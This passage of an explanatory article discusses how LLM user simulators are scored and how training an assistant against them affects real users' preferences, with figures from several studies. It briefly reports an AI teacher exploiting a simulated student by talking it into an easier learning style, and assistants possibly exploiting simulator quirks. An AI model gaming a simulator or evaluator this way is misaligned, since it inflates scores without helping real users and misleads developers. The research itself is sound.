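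*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* shows the effect in practice. One of its tests damaged a simulator by replacing the user's goal with a plausible alternative, such as a case analysis instead of a court petition. In samples of 100 sessions, the best of the four population scores ranked the undamaged simulator higher only 54% of the time. Users with the wrong goal presumably still ask for changes and report bugs at about the usual rates. The combined individual-level score ranked the undamaged simulator higher in every sample.

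Population scores can even improve when a simulator is damaged. The undamaged simulator wrote more turns than real users, so cutting its conversations short brought their length and mix of actions closer to those of human conversations. The shortened conversations had the better average population score in practically every sample, although the simulated users had lost the chance to inspect the work and ask for corrections.

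Approving broken work had a similar effect when only some simulated users did it. The score for the mix of actions always fell when all of them approved everything, but it was usually higher when half did than when none did, probably because the undamaged simulator objected more often than real people. A developer adjusting the proportion to raise the score would add users who approve broken work.

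Individual-level scores have a different limitation, because people often decide what they want during a conversation. In one real session, a beginner asked for help starting a YouTube channel and settled on alternate history. The simulated user, talking to a different agent, chose "Digital Mysteries". This replay got full marks for keeping the goal on VISTA and SWE-Together, while the new suite's judge rated it a major departure. But the real user had chosen alternate history after seeing an agent's suggestions, and might have chosen something else from another list.

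The individual scores are also too noisy for filtering single conversations. When the researchers pooled five types of damage and set a threshold that let through 5% of the damaged replays, their best individual-level score kept only 10% of the undamaged ones. Averages over many sessions are much more reliable.

The new suite detected all ten types of damage, but the researchers designed both the suite and the damage, and the types of damage correspond to the three levels the suite measures. The result shows that the suite can detect the failures its designers had in mind. A stronger test would use failures that someone else invented.

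### Training an assistant against a simulator

An unrealistic simulator can do more harm in training than in testing, because the assistant adapts to it. Suh and colleagues trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same judges and scoring rules, changing only the simulator. The simplest simulator was an LLM prompted to play a user. Another was the same LLM after SFT on human turns from WildChat.

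The researchers then tested each assistant with both simulators and recruited 283 people to compare assistants on writing tasks. Participants saw two replies side by side at each turn and continued from the one they preferred. The simulator rows in the table give the judges' scores out of 100.

| | Untrained assistant | Trained with prompted simulator | Trained with SFT simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
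| Tested with prompted simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Tested with SFT simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Preferred by people to the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the prompted simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points in conversations with that simulator, but people did not noticeably prefer it to the untrained version. The margin of error is about four points, so a small improvement is possible. People preferred the assistant trained with the SFT simulator to both alternatives, and it did equally well with the prompted simulator, which was not used in its training.

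Better prompting narrowed the gap. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real chatbot users, the assistant trained with the most simply prompted simulator beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Giving the prompted simulator real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and adding randomly chosen personas raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the SFT simulator still did better, at 68.4%. That result may be somewhat inflated, because WildBench's requests come from the same collection of chat logs as the SFT data, though not from the same conversations.

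A larger model improved the simulator only when it was fine-tuned on human data. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter SFT simulator with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the win rate against the untrained assistant from 68.4% to 75.0%. Using larger and newer models for the prompted simulator made no significant difference. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger LLM writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user.

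The experiment doesn't identify particular quirks that the assistant learned to exploit. The assistant may instead have encountered too narrow a range of behaviour. Exploitation is clearer in the case of the simulated student that an LLM teacher could talk into an easier learning style, because the same trick would not help the teacher with a real student.

SFT on human turns also does not make a simulator suitable for every purpose. UserLM-8B, which Naous and colleagues trained this way, scored only 62.0 on the Sim2Real benchmark, well below many prompted assistants. It included nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers in each turn as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A simulated customer has to follow detailed instructions, whereas a simulated chatbot user mostly needs to react realistically to what the assistant writes.

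### Behaviour with an unhelpful assistant

A simulator can match people in conversations with a competent assistant but behave unrealistically with a bad one. Developers need it to be realistic in both cases, because a useful test should reveal bad assistants and because training changes how an assistant behaves.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* checks part of this by measuring how much more often users respond negatively after the agent makes an error. If Δ is that increase, the score is

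100 × (1 − |Δ_sim − Δ_real| / 2)

But this score is lenient. If negative responses from real people rise by 30 percentage points after an error, a simulator that ignores errors completely, and so shows no increase, still scores 85.

A more demanding test would have both people and simulators talk to a deliberately unhelpful assistant. A developer could fit the simulator only to conversations with a good assistant, then check whether it expressed frustration, repeated itself and gave up about as often as people did with the unhelpful one. A simulator that had learned only the usual patterns would probably do these things less often than people.

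Such a test needs human conversations as well as simulated ones. When the Sim2Real researchers repeated part of their benchmark with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the ranking of five simulators stayed largely the same. But they had no human conversations with that agent, so the result doesn't show whether the simulators changed their behaviour as people would have.
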